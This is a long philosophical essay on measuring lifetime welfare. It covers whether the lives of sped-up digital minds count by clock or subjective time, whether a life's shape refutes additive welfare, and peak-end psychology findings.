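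Mogensen thinks this argument mistakes a gap in the model for a fact about minds. A railway diagram shows the order of the stations but not the travel times, and we can't infer from this that passengers don't care how long the journey takes. He points out that critics of computational theories of mind have long treated the absence of time as a defect. Defenders usually answer that we can add information about how long the brain takes to perform each operation, and in doing so they concede that the bare model is incomplete.

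A commenter on the 2023 version tried to save the argument without appealing to computation. The commenter described two identical brains that go through the same physical events, one at twice the speed, so that signals travel twice as fast and the gaps between firings are half as long. The commenter thought any plausible theory should give the pleasures and pains in both brains the same total value. Mogensen replied that a model of the brain that leaves out time is incomplete for the same reason as before. He stressed, however, that he was only criticising one argument for equal value and had no positive argument that the two brains differ in value.

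When the commenter asked what such a model fails to explain about consciousness, Mogensen answered that it doesn't explain how experience unfolds in time. That is a fair point about the science of consciousness, but it does little to show that welfare should be measured in clock time. A complete account of the brain would also include its temperature, yet we don't weight pain by temperature when we measure welfare.

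Pauses are a problem for the clock measure. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to the idea that digital systems could be conscious, quotes a question from Shiller. If we stop a computation in the middle of an experience and restart it 1,000 years later, does the experience stretch over the whole interval, or does the subject feel nothing in between? Suppose that Simone's copy has a headache at level −1 when the engineers pause her for 1,000 years. If the headache continues through the pause, it lowers her total by 1,000 level-years, even though she never notices the pause.

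It is more natural to say that she feels nothing during the pause. But slow computing can consist largely of very short pauses. A commenter on Mogensen's summary observed that lowering a processor's clock speed only lengthens the wait between steps and does not slow the signals inside it. The commenter thought this wait mattered no more than a period of unconsciousness.

Suppose the signals take a nanosecond to settle at each step. A processor that takes a billion steps per second is always busy, while one that takes a million steps per second is idle 99.9 per cent of the time. If there is no experience while the processor is idle, a life contains the same amount of conscious clock time on either processor, even though it takes a thousand times as long to run on the slower one. Both measures then assign the two lives the same value.

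Someone who favours clock time could reply that an experience persists until the next step replaces it, as the picture on a liquid crystal display stays on the screen until the display refreshes. Mogensen raises this possibility for human brains. And if engineers built circuits in which signals settled faster, conscious clock time would shrink. Still, deriving V/k from the length of a run requires assuming that experience fills the same proportion of the time at every speed, and nobody knows whether it does.

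Another possibility is that timing helps determine which computation a process performs. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* describes a proposal of this kind by O'Ritchie and Klein, based on computing tasks in which a system must act at the right time. If they are right about minds, the runs of Simone's simulation may not all be the same computation, and we could no longer assume that they produce the same experiences.

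### Counting experiences

We could avoid choosing between kinds of time by counting experiences. If consciousness comes in separate frames, like a film, Simone and her copies all have the same number of frames. The 2015 blogger considers this idea but doubts that experience is made of self-contained units. If time itself came in smallest units, counting those wouldn't help, because a fast life takes up fewer of them than a slow one.

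Mogensen objects that continuous consciousness seems possible even if human consciousness comes in frames. In a continuous mind, an hour of pain might contain no definite number of experiences, or infinitely many, or just one. If every unbroken stretch counts as one experience, eight hours of pain between two periods of unconsciousness would be no worse than one second of it. So the number of frames can't be the basic measure of how much pain there is, and we need some other reason to care how finely frames divide the pain.

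One possible reason is that a mind with shorter frames picks up peaks of pain that a slower mind blurs together. Suppose the badness of a pain is the square of its intensity, and a pain alternates evenly between 2 and 8. A mind that registers each change suffers an average badness of (4 + 64) ÷ 2 = 34, while one that blurs them into a steady 5 suffers 5² = 25. Mogensen notes that shorter frames would not make a constant pain any worse. This effect also makes no difference between Simone and her copies, because they blur the same things.

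The other reason he considers is that there might be gaps between frames. Suppose that each burst of pain lasts x milliseconds and that an unconscious gap of y milliseconds follows it. Pain then fills x/(x + y) of the time. If a faster frame rate squeezes the gaps and leaves the bursts as long as before, more of each second is painful. The most this can achieve is to remove the gaps altogether, so that pain fills all of the time. The largest possible increase is therefore

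(x + y)/x = 1 + y/x

If the gaps between bursts of consciousness are as long as the bursts, a minute of pain can become at most twice as bad. For it to become a million times as bad, people would have to be conscious for only a millionth of their waking lives, or about 0.06 seconds in a sixteen-hour day. As Mogensen says, clock time still matters on this theory, because the pain gets worse only by filling more of it.

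Simone's copies don't get even this limited benefit, because when engineers speed up a whole simulation, they shorten the bursts along with the gaps. Pain fills the same fraction of a shorter life, so adding up the conscious clock time gives V/k again.

Kalish credits Michael St. Jules with pointing out that if frames have no duration, we would have to count them, because instants with gaps between them add up to zero clock time however many there are. All of Simone's copies would then have equally good lives. Mogensen found the objection interesting and said he would have to think more about it. But neither he nor Kalish has any evidence that experience consists of such instants, and Kalish thinks it unlikely. If continuous minds were also possible, we would still need a way to compare a number of instants with a length of time.

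### Adding up over the subject

The last theory Mogensen considers is that felt duration depends on how fast we think compared with how fast things happen around us. This could explain why a car crash seems to last for minutes. But a pain doesn't seem worse just because the sufferer's thoughts are racing, so Mogensen concludes that felt duration in this sense does not matter in itself.

Kalish replies that this example leads us to imagine the wrong thing. When we picture faster thinking, we picture a mind racing while the person who notices it stays the same. If we sped up everything in the mind, including whatever does the perceiving, the world would appear to move in slow motion. Kalish suggests that we should add up welfare over the amount of subject it happens to:

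∫ E(t) T′(t) dt

Here E(t) is the level of welfare at clock time t, and T′(t) is how fast the relevant mental processes run at that time. If they run k times faster throughout a life, T′(t) equals k, so the total is k × V/k = V. The formula also covers lives that change speed. The total for the woman whose bad years the engineers ran ten times faster is still zero.

Kalish supports the formula by comparing experience with other processes in the brain. A brain that runs at half speed takes twice as long to process a given amount of a hormone, but we wouldn't say it has processed twice as much because each molecule was there for twice as long. Kalish sees no reason to measure experience differently. The comparison is helpful, but other quantities do build up with clock time. A lamp that burns for two hours gives out twice as much light as one that burns equally brightly for one, and someone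 who favours clock time will say that pain adds up in the same way.

When Kalish put the idea to Mogensen, Mogensen asked why we should identify ourselves with our thoughts and not with our feelings. If the subject is the feelings, there is no separate process against which to measure them. Kalish takes this seriously and doesn't claim to have a complete answer. The problem doesn't arise for every good, however. For example, if we count achievements one by one, speeding up a life doesn't change how many it contains.

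Kalish's own conviction comes mainly from an example based on the cartoon *Rick and Morty*, in which arcade customers live an entire human life in a few minutes of play. If you took off a headset and found that your whole life so far had been such a game, it would be hard to believe that your years of love and grief counted only as much as a few minutes of ordinary feeling. Kalish admits that you would be just as shocked if the machine had given you false memories of those years. But in that case you would learn that the years never happened, whereas in the game you really lived through them.

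This judgment can carry some weight even if nobody can explain it. In an outline of the thesis, *Draft Amnesty Week Response to Mogenson on Subjective Time*, Kalish appeals to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting general principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. On that method, a firm judgment about a case is evidence for principles that agree with it. Mogensen reasonably asks defenders of subjective time to say what it is and why it matters, but he gives no deeper explanation of why clock time would matter either, and his paper does not argue that it does.

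### How much confidence to place in each measure

Jason Schukraft, whose work on animals inspired Mogensen's paper, supports subjective time by comparing duration with intensity. If two animals get the same electric shock and one feels more pain, the pain matters, not the voltage. Schukraft thinks we should treat duration the same way. In his summary, Mogensen answers that the comparison only shows that we should time the pain instead of the shock. If your hand touches a stove for a second and burns for an hour, the hour is what counts, but we can still measure it with a clock. This seems right, so the comparison leaves the question open.

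Schukraft gave 70 per cent credence to the claim that animals differ in their rate of experience in a way that matters morally. Mogensen suggests 10 to 30 per cent, although he says his view is not very stable. He accepts that the rates may well differ but doubts that the difference matters morally. He also thinks we should give much less weight to fast digital minds than we otherwise might.

How much less is hard to say, because it depends on the speed at which we assume the two measures agree. Suppose someone gives the subjective measure a credence of 20 per cent and the clock measure 80 per cent, and assumes that they agree about the value of lives at human speed. At k = 1,000, the expected value of the fast copy's life is 0.2V + 0.8V/1,000, or about a fifth of the value of Simone's. More speed would hardly reduce this, because the expected value never falls below 0.2V. If we assume instead,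 with the same credences, that the measures agree about lives at k = 1,000, then Simone's life is worth either the same as her copy's or 1,000 times as much, and its expected value is about 800 times that of her copy's. Neither measure gives us a reason to treat human speed as the standard.

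## The shape of a life and whether it refutes additivity

One life begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth, continues through setbacks in early adulthood, and ends with success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. Another begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by a disastrous midlife and a miserable old age. In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman supposes that the two lives contain equal sums of momentary welfare, with the retirement in one as good as the childhood in the other. He thinks most people would still judge the first life better for the person who lives it, whereas additivity implies that the two are equally good.

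Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, quotes a numerical version from Larry Temkin's *Rethinking the Good*. Temkin divides a life into five twenty-year periods, at levels 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and compares it with a life that has the same levels in reverse. Each life totals 5,000 level-years. If the falling life ended at level 12 instead of 10, its total would be 5,040, and an additivist would have to call it the better life.

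Velleman objects that additivity rules out, from the start, preferences that seem perfectly reasonable, though he does not insist that the uphill life is better. Someone might instead prefer great joys and sorrows to steady contentment with the same sum, or agree with the economist Amartya Sen, who favours equal levels throughout a life. But a reasonable judgment can be false, so these examples refute additivity only if at least one of the judgments is correct.

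### Can a childhood limit a life?

Velleman supports the judgment with an argument about childhood that he borrowed from the philosopher Connie Rosati. Suppose that everyone lives for 80 years at levels between −100 and +100. A girl who spends her first fifteen years at −50 accumulates −750 level-years. Her total can't exceed 6,500 − 750 = 5,750, however well the other 65 years go. If she had spent those fifteen years at +50, her total could have reached 7,250 and couldn't have fallen below −5,750.

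Velleman finds it hard to believe that a childhood sets limits like these. After reading the first chapters of a biography, he says, we don't think of the subject as "fifteen years in the hole", even though we know how well those years went. Rosati pointed out to him that people sometimes regret a late start in a career or a relationship, as if they had permanently lost something. Velleman accepts that a bad start can permanently lower the value of a life and denies only that it must. He also suspects that these people regret waiting so long to begin something that gave their lives a theme, rather than their low welfare when they were young.

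The additive view is less extreme than the talk of limits makes it sound. It implies that if two people's later years are equally good, the one with the happier childhood has the better life. Hersch and Weltman remark that anyone who thinks a bad childhood doesn't make a life worse at all has to explain why we try so hard to give children good ones. Much of that effort is meant to prepare them for adulthood, but surely not all of it. The argument about childhood therefore adds little to the original comparison of the uphill and downhill lives.

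### Five explanations

Dorsey compares O. J. Simpson with an invented mirror image, J. O. Nospmis. Simpson was a football star and film actor until he stood trial for murder in his mid-forties. The jury acquitted him, but his reputation never recovered, and he later went to prison for another crime. Nospmis grows up amid gang violence and goes to prison for armed robbery at 25. After her release she coaches basketball at a club for troubled youth, works her way up to coaching a university team that twice reaches the national semifinals, and ends her career as a popular broadcaster. Dorsey thinks her life has something good that Simpson's lacks, and he distinguishes five possible explanations of what it is.

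According to the instrumental explanation, a rise is good because of its effects. People enjoy seeing their lives improve, and they grieve over what they have lost. Additivists can accept this, because the enjoyment and the grief already count at the times they occur. Dorsey objects that the difference between the lives remains even if we remove these effects, for example by imagining that Simpson hates prison but never thinks about his former fame.

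On the pro-attitude explanation, a rise is good for people who want one. Dorsey replies that Nospmis may have wanted to leave prison, to coach and even to redeem her early mistakes without wanting her life to slope upwards. In *The Shape of a Life and Desire Satisfaction*, Bruckner defends a pro-attitude explanation, arguing that a desire theory can account for the value philosophers have found in certain shapes. He allows that a shape most people favour could be bad for someone. A desire theorist could also reply to Dorsey that wanting to redeem one's mistakes is already a desire about how the parts of one's life fit together.

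Dorsey prefers the relational explanation, which he finds in Velleman. A narrative relation links events so that one gets its meaning from another, as when success rewards earlier effort. On this explanation, the rise has no value of its own but is a sign that the events in the life stand in good relations. Dorsey thinks the most important relations are those that tie events together into a long-term project. Clark, in *Narrative, Self-Realization, and the Shape of a Life*, argues instead that some shapes matter because they are self-realizations, not because they are narratives.

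The later-is-better explanation comes from Michael Slote, who thinks that a good may count for more because it comes late in life. We can express this by giving later periods more weight. If the weights for Temkin's five periods are 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1 and 1.2, the rising life is worth 5,400 and the falling life 4,600. Velleman doubts that timing itself matters. He suspects that if people knew only that they would have ten successful years, they would not care whether those years came in their thirties or their fifties, but that they would care if they learned that the early success would lead to a decline and the late success would complete a long ascent.

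The intrinsic explanation makes the rise itself good. Joshua Glasgow holds that gains in momentary welfare are good in themselves and losses bad in themselves. As he puts it, "It is bad to be worse off than you used to be." Frances Kamm agrees that inclines are better than declines. According to Fletcher, in *All's Well That Ends Well?*, she thinks this holds even if the bad parts of both lives are equally redeemed. Neither offers a formula, but the simplest one would be:

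V = ∫₀ᵀ w(t) dt + c × (total gains − total losses)

Here c is the number of level-years that a gain of one level is worth. If c is 10, Temkin's rising life is worth 5,000 + (10 × 80) = 5,800, and the falling life is worth 4,200.

Under this formula, total gains minus total losses always equals the final level minus the initial one, so a steady climb earns the same bonus as a life that plunges and recovers, provided that they start and end at the same levels. The formula is therefore close to Fletcher's own view that a person's level at the end of life contributes more than their level at any other point. To make the plunge lower the bonus, Glasgow and Kamm could say that a loss subtracts more than an equal gain adds.

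The formula also implies that some early misery improves a life. If we lower a girl's level by one for her first five years and change nothing afterwards, she loses 5 level-years from the sum but gains 10 from the steeper rise. With a smaller c, early misery could still improve her life, but it would have to be shorter. Anyone who thinks that a rise is good in itself needs some way to avoid this result, which seems at least as hard to accept as a childhood that sets limits.

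### A rise with no story behind it

To separate the explanations, Dorsey imagines two people who spend their whole lives connected to machines that stimulate pleasure. One person's pleasure starts at zero and increases a little twice a year. The other's starts high and decreases on the same schedule, so both lives contain the same total pleasure. Nothing else good or bad happens to either of them.

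| Explanation | Is the rising life better? | Can an unweighted sum allow for this? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Only if noticing the rise has good effects | Yes, by counting those effects when they occur |
| Pro-attitude | Only if the person wants a rise | Yes, if a satisfied desire benefits the person at particular times |
| Relational | No, because no events are linked in a valuable way | Yes here, but philosophers disagree about lives that do have a story |
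| Later-is-better | Yes | No, because it gives later times more weight |
| Intrinsic | Yes | Not if welfare at a moment depends on that moment alone |

Dorsey finds it very implausible that the order of the pleasures matters here. Another of his examples involves two equally successful people who each enjoy a weekly glass of red wine. One enjoys it slightly more every year and the other slightly less, but their total enjoyment is the same. He can't believe that this difference makes one life better than the other. He also applies the idea to a single weekend that starts badly and ends well.

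Dorsey's remaining example compares two real careers. Jack McKeon managed baseball teams for decades with moderate success and won the World Series in his seventies. John Riggins, a football player, had his best season at 33 and later became a regional sports broadcaster. Dorsey sees no reason to prefer McKeon's life merely because its high point came later, since each man succeeded at the kind of project he had.

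The machine is the best of these tests. Someone who favours the intrinsic explanation can say that the change in the enjoyment of wine is too small for us to notice its effect, and that McKeon and Riggins differ in far too many ways. But the rise in pleasure on the machine can be as large as we like, and nothing else differs between the two lives. Kauppinen (2014), in *The Narrative Calculus*, also thinks the machine case may be Dorsey's most convincing example.

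Glasgow has a case that supports the opposite view. You can live a year that begins with you lonely and unemployed and ends with you in love and in a job you like, or the same year in reverse. Luck alone brings or takes away the love and the job, so no effort is rewarded or wasted. The improving year still seems better. Kauppinen agrees that it is better but denies that the improvement itself explains why. Since the changes are due to luck, he can't easily say that the year is better because it makes a better story. But it is hard to imagine being in love on 31 December without thinking about the following January, and this may affect our judgment of the year. The lives on the machine have no following year, so I give the machine case more weight than this one, though not enough to settle the matter.

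### Why no formula would be enough for Velleman

Slote's weights and the formula for gains and losses both calculate the value of a life from its welfare curve. Velleman thinks no such formula could work. He compares two people who each suffer a misfortune. One learns from it, while the other goes on to learn equally valuable things from an encyclopedia. If they are equally well off at every moment, their curves are identical, so any formula that uses only the curve must give their lives the same value. Velleman thinks the lives differ in value, because the lesson redeems the misfortune, while reading the encyclopedia only makes up for it.

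Velleman thinks learning from a misfortune matters because it changes the meaning of the misfortune in the story of one's life. The misfortune doesn't gain value simply by being useful, because the value of a means doesn't add to the value of what it leads to. If it did, he says, we would have to pursue our goals by the most roundabout route to collect the most value along the way.

Velleman calls the value of a life a strongly irreducible second-order good. A second-order good consists in some fact about other goods. A just distribution of wealth is an example, if justice makes a society better without adding to its total wealth. If justice depended only on the relative size of people's shares, we could work it out from the amounts. But if it depends on what people deserve, we also need to know how they have behaved. Velleman thinks the value of a life likewise can't be worked out from how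 well off the person is at each moment. He replies "Surely not" to the claim by Bigelow and two co-authors that two people who are equally well off at all times in lives of equal length must have equally good lives.

He accepts the strange consequence that moving welfare around within a life can benefit someone without giving them more welfare. He explains this by saying that people have an interest in being well off at each moment and a separate interest in having a good life. Someone with a few good weeks left might therefore reasonably be willing to die now if that would give their life a better ending.

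Velleman also suggests that no amount of happiness could make up for certain bad turns in a life. This would explain why the Athenian statesman Solon refused to call King Croesus happy before knowing how Croesus's life would end. But strong irreducibility doesn't imply this claim, because it leaves open how much the story matters compared with the sum. Suppose that redeeming a misfortune is worth 200 level-years. We couldn't discover this from the curves, since the redeemed and unredeemed lives have the same curve, but 200 additional level-years of happiness would still make up for the lack of redemption.

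### Counting the story within the moments

Velleman's case against additivity depends on his claim that how well someone is doing at a moment can't reflect how that moment relates to earlier and later events. Dorsey denies this. He imagines someone who wanders into a theatre full of college athletes and happens to win the Heisman Trophy, the award for the best player in American college football. Winning may be good for this person, but Dorsey thinks the same moment is better for an athlete who has worked for it for years. If Dorsey is right, the athlete's years of work affect how well he is doing when he wins, so a sum of his welfare at each moment can include their effect.

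Suppose an uphill life has forty years at −2 followed by forty at +5, and a downhill life has the same years in reverse. Each totals 120 level-years. Now suppose the uphill life's story is good enough to raise every level by one, and the downhill life's story lowers every level by the same amount. The uphill life then totals (40 × −1) + (40 × 6) = 200, and the downhill life totals 40. Dorsey considers the worry that redeeming the bad years would remove the slope. He answers that low moments can improve and still be low, and that hardship makes the later high moments better too. In this example, the uphill life still rises, from −1 to +6.

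Velleman says that we judge how someone is doing at a moment from the perspective of that moment. Dorsey thinks this could mean that only events at that moment contribute to welfare then, which still allows their value to depend on other events. If it means instead that we must ignore all relations to other times, it merely restates the claim Dorsey rejects. He adds that his view and Velleman's can rank all lives in the same order, so we can't choose between them by judging which lives are better.

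This looks a little like what Broome calls dispersion, but Dorsey says the value of the moments explains the value of the life, so he isn't dividing up a total he already has. The Heisman example gives him some independent support, since we can judge that the athlete is doing better than the lucky visitor without knowing how good either life is as a whole. But the example supports only the claim that the past affects how well someone is doing at a given moment.

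### Welfare effects that run backwards in time

Brown argues in *Additive Value and the Shape of a Life* that Dorsey has not yet reconciled additivity with the importance of a life's shape. Even if relations between events affect momentary welfare, they might also improve a life directly, and the sum of momentary welfare would omit that improvement. Additivists must therefore hold that relations affect lifetime welfare only by affecting momentary welfare. This claim avoids counting the same relation twice, and Brown grants that simplicity would favour it if it explained everything, but he doesn't think it does.

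Brown's main worry is that early events can matter because of what comes later. If later success makes up for a hard childhood, and can add value to a life only by making its moments better, it seems that the success has to make the childhood itself less bad. Brown imagines an athlete who trains for years and wins the trophy. A year later, the athlete behaves so insufferably at an anniversary party that all their friends abandon them. On Dorsey's view, the athlete might have been doing much less well at the moment of winning than anyone could have known. Dorsey accepts this sort of consequence, and says that winning the Heisman was less good for Simpson at the time because of his later downfall.

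Such effects don't require causes that work backwards. If someone promises on Monday to come on Friday and then stays away, the absence breaks the promise without changing anything that happened on Monday. Velleman agrees that causation isn't a problem but still finds the effects hard to believe. We don't say that a man who died in the middle of a busy career did worse and worse towards the end because he kept forming ambitions that his death would frustrate. If someone has a hard childhood and a good adulthood, we may say that the adulthood made up for the childhood, but not that it made the childhood better.

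Campbell (2015), in *When the Shape of a Life Matters*, finds it natural to let future events affect how well off someone is now. A woman who spends a great deal of money and effort on a law degree is wasting her time now if she will eventually fail and get nothing out of it, and Campbell thinks this makes her worse off now than a student who will succeed. Brown could agree that the years of study went badly but deny that she was worse off at any moment during them. That seems the better description. If she spent a happy evening with friends in her first year, it is hard to believe that she was doing less well that evening because of an exam she would fail two years later.

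But additivists can get the totals they want without letting later events change earlier welfare. In the example with two lives of 80 years, I raised or lowered every year's level by one. We could instead change only the last forty years, by two levels each. The uphill life then has forty years at −2 and forty at +7, which total 200, and the downhill life has forty at +5 and forty at −4, which total 40, the same totals as before. The success is better because of the struggle that led to it, and the failure is worse because of the success that came before it. This works as long as the person is still alive when the outcome arrives.

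Brown also thinks that Dorsey's reply undermines the example it is supposed to explain, because it no longer leaves us with two lives that have equal sums and different values. Velleman stipulated that the uphill and downhill lives had equal sums. If those sums left out the value of relations, the true totals are 200 and 40, so it is no surprise that the uphill life seems better. If they included it, additivity implies that the lives are equally good, and the judgment that the uphill life is better is false.

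Someone might reply that the lives have equal sums before we adjust for relations. Brown answers that this description can't support the relational explanation, because it assumes that the explanation is true. He adds that if we already take relations into account when we ordinarily judge moments, as the Heisman example suggests, then we probably weren't reacting to unadjusted sums when we considered Velleman's lives.

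### Two meanings of "shape"

Campbell draws a distinction that helps with Brown's dilemma. He calls goods such as happiness and knowledge first-order goods, because they benefit people regardless of how their other benefits are arranged. The first-order shape of a life is the curve that counts only these goods at each time. A second curve counts everything that is good or bad for the person at each time, including any benefit from the first-order shape. For a hedonist, the two curves are always the same.

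When people compare Velleman's lives, they hear about deprivation, triumph and misery. Few of them know what a complete measure of momentary welfare would add, so they are much more likely to be comparing first-order shapes. Brown is wrong to think that the additivist's description must be circular, because we can stipulate that two lives contain equal amounts of happiness and knowledge without assuming anything about relations between events. If the uphill life is still better, the sum of first-order goods leaves something out, but the complete sum may not. The additivist must reject Velleman's stipulation that the complete sums are equal, but this seems a small concession, since the additivist never accepted that lives with equal sums could differ in value.

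Campbell thinks that if a downhill first-order shape is bad for someone, it is slightly bad for them at every moment, even during a happy childhood. If the decline gets steeper, he thinks the harm is greatest near the end. The harm in childhood is another effect of the future on the present, and an additivist could avoid this effect by counting the harm only once the decline has begun.

Could the complete curve also be good or bad for someone? Campbell imagines Zack, who believes it would be very good to have exactly the same curve as Charlie Chaplin's. Suppose Zack is right, and Chaplin himself received this benefit at a particular time. If the curve already includes the benefit, Chaplin had that curve partly because having it benefited him. If it doesn't, adding the benefit would change the curve, and Chaplin would no longer have the one that was supposed to benefit him.

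A circular explanation can still give a definite answer. If someone starts life at level 0, ends it with first-order goods worth 90, and gets a final bonus equal to a tenth of the rise in her complete curve, including the bonus, then her final level must be 100, because 90 + (0.1 × 100) = 100. The bonus helps to explain its own size, but only one size is possible. Chaplin's case is worse, because it is consistent to say that he gets the benefit and also consistent to say that he doesn't. If he gets it, he has the special curve and so deserves it, but if he doesn't, his curve is ordinary and he doesn't deserve it.

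Campbell concludes that the complete curve can't benefit anyone at a particular time, and he doubts that it could benefit someone without doing so at any time. Suppose a trusted source writes to tell you that you have suffered a terrible harm of this timeless kind. You realise that it wasn't bad for you yesterday, isn't today and won't be tomorrow, and you decide that you don't mind. Velleman could answer that you should mind, because the harm makes your life worse and you have an interest in your life as a whole as well as in its moments. The example will persuade only people who already think that every harm must happen at some time. Campbell has shown how an additivist can make sense of shape, but he hasn't refuted Velleman.

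### Hersch and Weltman's atomism

Dorsey preserves additivity by letting welfare at a moment depend on other times. Hersch and Weltman want to keep both additivity and the view that welfare at a moment depends only on that moment. They divide momentary welfare into three parts. The discrete part is what someone enjoys at the time, such as pleasure. The retrospective part is the value the present has in light of the past, and the expectational part comes from what the person expects, or could reasonably expect, of the future. A theory of welfare can then specify which memories and expectations count.

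One of their examples is an actor called Val, who toils in obscurity from 1980 to 2004 and wins an Academy Award in 2005. The award adds more to Val's welfare because of those years, but only from 2005 onwards. It doesn't make the earlier years any better. If a rising life is better than a falling one, on this view, it has a larger sum. They say that we can draw two curves with different slopes and the same area, but that such curves may not accurately describe any pair of lives. So they accept the side of Brown's dilemma on which the sums were never equal, and I think Campbell's distinction entitles them to do so.

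It is less clear that their view makes welfare depend on the present alone. They say the relevant relation holds between two present facts: Val is winning the award, and Val is now someone who has toiled. But any fact about the past can be restated as a present fact in this way. Suppose a perfect copy of Val came into existence this morning, with all of Val's memories of hardship, and received the same award. If the award is worth as much to the copy, the actual years of work don't matter, and the athlete's trophy need not be worth more than one that a lucky visitor wins while falsely remembering years of training. If the award is worth less to the copy, welfare at a moment depends on what happened earlier. I think it is worth less, so judgments about shape count against the view that welfare at a moment depends only on that moment, and they count against adding up the welfare of moments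 only if we keep that view.

Hersch and Weltman treat the future differently from Dorsey and Kauppinen. Kauppinen also adds up the values of events, but lets later events change those values. On his view, an athlete's painful training contributes positively if it helps to win a championship and negatively if the athlete loses. Hersch and Weltman say that the training is good for the athlete to the extent that one could expect it to help. They compare it to an investment, whose price today depends on what people expect it to earn. A later loss can make the athlete worse off afterwards, so bad luck still affects the total.

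The hard cases involve events after a person's death. Dorsey describes a physicist called Albert, who dies a year before he would have completed his life's research. Joan, a student he trained, completes it for his sake. Dorsey thinks this makes Albert's life better. Hersch and Weltman reply that Albert had good reason to expect the research to be completed, since he had trained talented students and built the tools they needed, and that this expectation benefited him while he was alive. Their view implies that Albert's life would have been no worse if a freak accident had prevented Joan from finishing. They accept this, and suggest that we may be confusing the value of the research with its value for Albert. They also allow that someone who disagrees could extend the sum to times after death, so that Albert's total would continue to change when he could no longer experience anything.

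## Whether judgments about shape can be trusted

The case against additivity depends on how people compare lives like the ones Velleman describes. Psychologists have found that when people judge a sequence of good and bad experiences, they often give a lot of weight to how it ends and very little to how long it lasts. This may be why a rising life seems better than a falling one with the same total welfare. It also casts doubt on people's judgments about lives that differ mainly in length.

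### Choosing the longer pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, asked 32 male students to put a hand in painfully cold water twice. In the short trial, they kept one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, they kept the other hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds, then left it in for another 30 seconds while the experimenters warmed the water to about 15°C, which still hurt. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two chose the long one.

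On a scale from 0 to 14, the students' average discomfort was about 8.4 after a minute in both trials, and it fell by 2.65 points during the long trial's extra half-minute. If it fell steadily, the long trial added about 7 × 30 = 210 point-seconds of discomfort to the short trial's total. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points, 17 chose the long trial. Of the other 11, who felt little or no improvement, 5 chose the long trial and 6 the short one. When the researchers repeated the experiment without asking for continuous ratings, 24 of 37 people chose the long trial.

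Seventeen of the original 32 correctly reported that the long trial had lasted longer, but this hardly affected what they chose. Their choices correlated only 0.16 with their judgments of length, compared with 0.80 with their judgments of overall discomfort. After comparing the lengths, one student muttered that the choice didn't seem to make much sense.

Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. It violates what they call temporal monotonicity, the principle that adding moments of pain to the end of an episode can only make it worse. They doubt that the students would have kept their hands in the slowly warming water if someone had offered them a dry towel after the first minute.

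Both trials ended in an improvement, and the short trial's was steeper, because the student took the hand out of the water while the pain was still at 8.4. The long trial has the better shape only if we stop drawing the curve just before the hand comes out. This is a problem for a defender of shape who says that the long trial really was better because it improved towards the end. The problem doesn't arise for whole lives, since no relief follows the last moment of a life.

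### The peak and the end

Kahneman and his co-authors explain the choice by the peak-end rule, under which people judge an episode by roughly the average of its most intense and last moments. In an earlier experiment by Varey and Kahneman, people read lists of discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes during an unpleasant experience. They judged the series 2-5-8-4 to be much less unpleasant than 2-5-8, although it only adds five more minutes of discomfort. If each rating stands for five minutes, the longer series has a higher total (95 point-minutes against 75) but a lower average of peak and end (6 against 8). The peak and the end together accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in people's judgments, and duration for only another 3 per cent. These people had all the ratings in front of them, so forgetting can't explain the result.

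Length mattered just as little to colonoscopy patients, whose procedures took between 4 and 69 minutes. It had no significant effect on how bad they later said the experience had been.

In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) give a simple reason to think length should matter. Nine painful injections are worse than seven because they include two more. To test whether people judge their own experiences this way, they showed 32 students short films without plots. The pleasant films lasted an average of 36.5 seconds in their short versions and 110.5 seconds in their long ones. Students rated their overall pleasure at 49.7 out of 100 for the short versions and 52.9 for the long ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

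Boredom is part of the explanation. By the end of a 100-second film of a puppy playing with a flower, the students' average feeling had dropped slightly below neutral. But across all the films, Fredrickson and Kahneman found that length affected the overall ratings only by changing how people felt from moment to moment. The wording may also have contributed, since someone who marks a line between "no pleasure at all" and "a great deal of pleasure" might be reporting how intense the pleasure was rather than its total amount. The cold-water experiment is harder to explain this way, because the students had to choose which pain to go through again.

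Later research mostly supports the peak-end rule. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a correlation of 0.58 between people's overall judgments and the peak and end of their experiences. Duration had almost no effect. But the average of all the moments predicted judgments about as well as the peak and end. Since pleasant experiences tend to have pleasant peaks and endings, it can be hard to tell whether people are judging by the average or by the peak and end.

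Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, tried to separate the effects of peaks and endings on remembered happiness from the effect of the average. Several times a day for four weeks, they asked 1,889 people how they felt, and afterwards they asked how happy those people had been. Peaks and endings influenced the answers even after the researchers accounted for the average. The size of the effect depended on how the researchers worded the question, and the best and last weeks mattered more than the best and last single moments.

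A bias toward good endings is common but not universal. The peak-end rule predicts that people will be less pleased with a very good gift followed by a lesser one than with the very good gift alone. *No Peak-End Rule for Simple Positive Experiences Observed in Children and Adults* (2019) reports three experiments with 988 people aged 2 to 97 that did not find this effect. *First impressions or good endings?* (Sinclair, Wang and Adcock, 2024) reports nine studies with 569 people, in which preferences depended on when the rewards came and when the researchers asked.

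An earlier experiment by Fredrickson suggests that people care about endings because they are endings, not only because they remember them best. Pairs of strangers talked for several hours. Among people who thought they would not meet again, feelings during the final conversation closely matched their opinion of the whole relationship. This match disappeared among those who expected to continue another day, although the final conversation was just as recent for them. A philosopher who sees lives as stories could welcome this result, since the same conversation plays a different role in a story when it is the last one.

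### Judging whole lives

*End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) reports three studies in which people judged a wonderful life that ended abruptly to be better than one that continued for some mildly pleasant years. The researchers named this the James Dean effect, after the film star who died at 24. They named the reverse effect after the writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn. A terrible life seemed more desirable with some extra years that were bad but less terrible. Adding the moderate years to the middle of a life had a weaker effect than adding them to the end.

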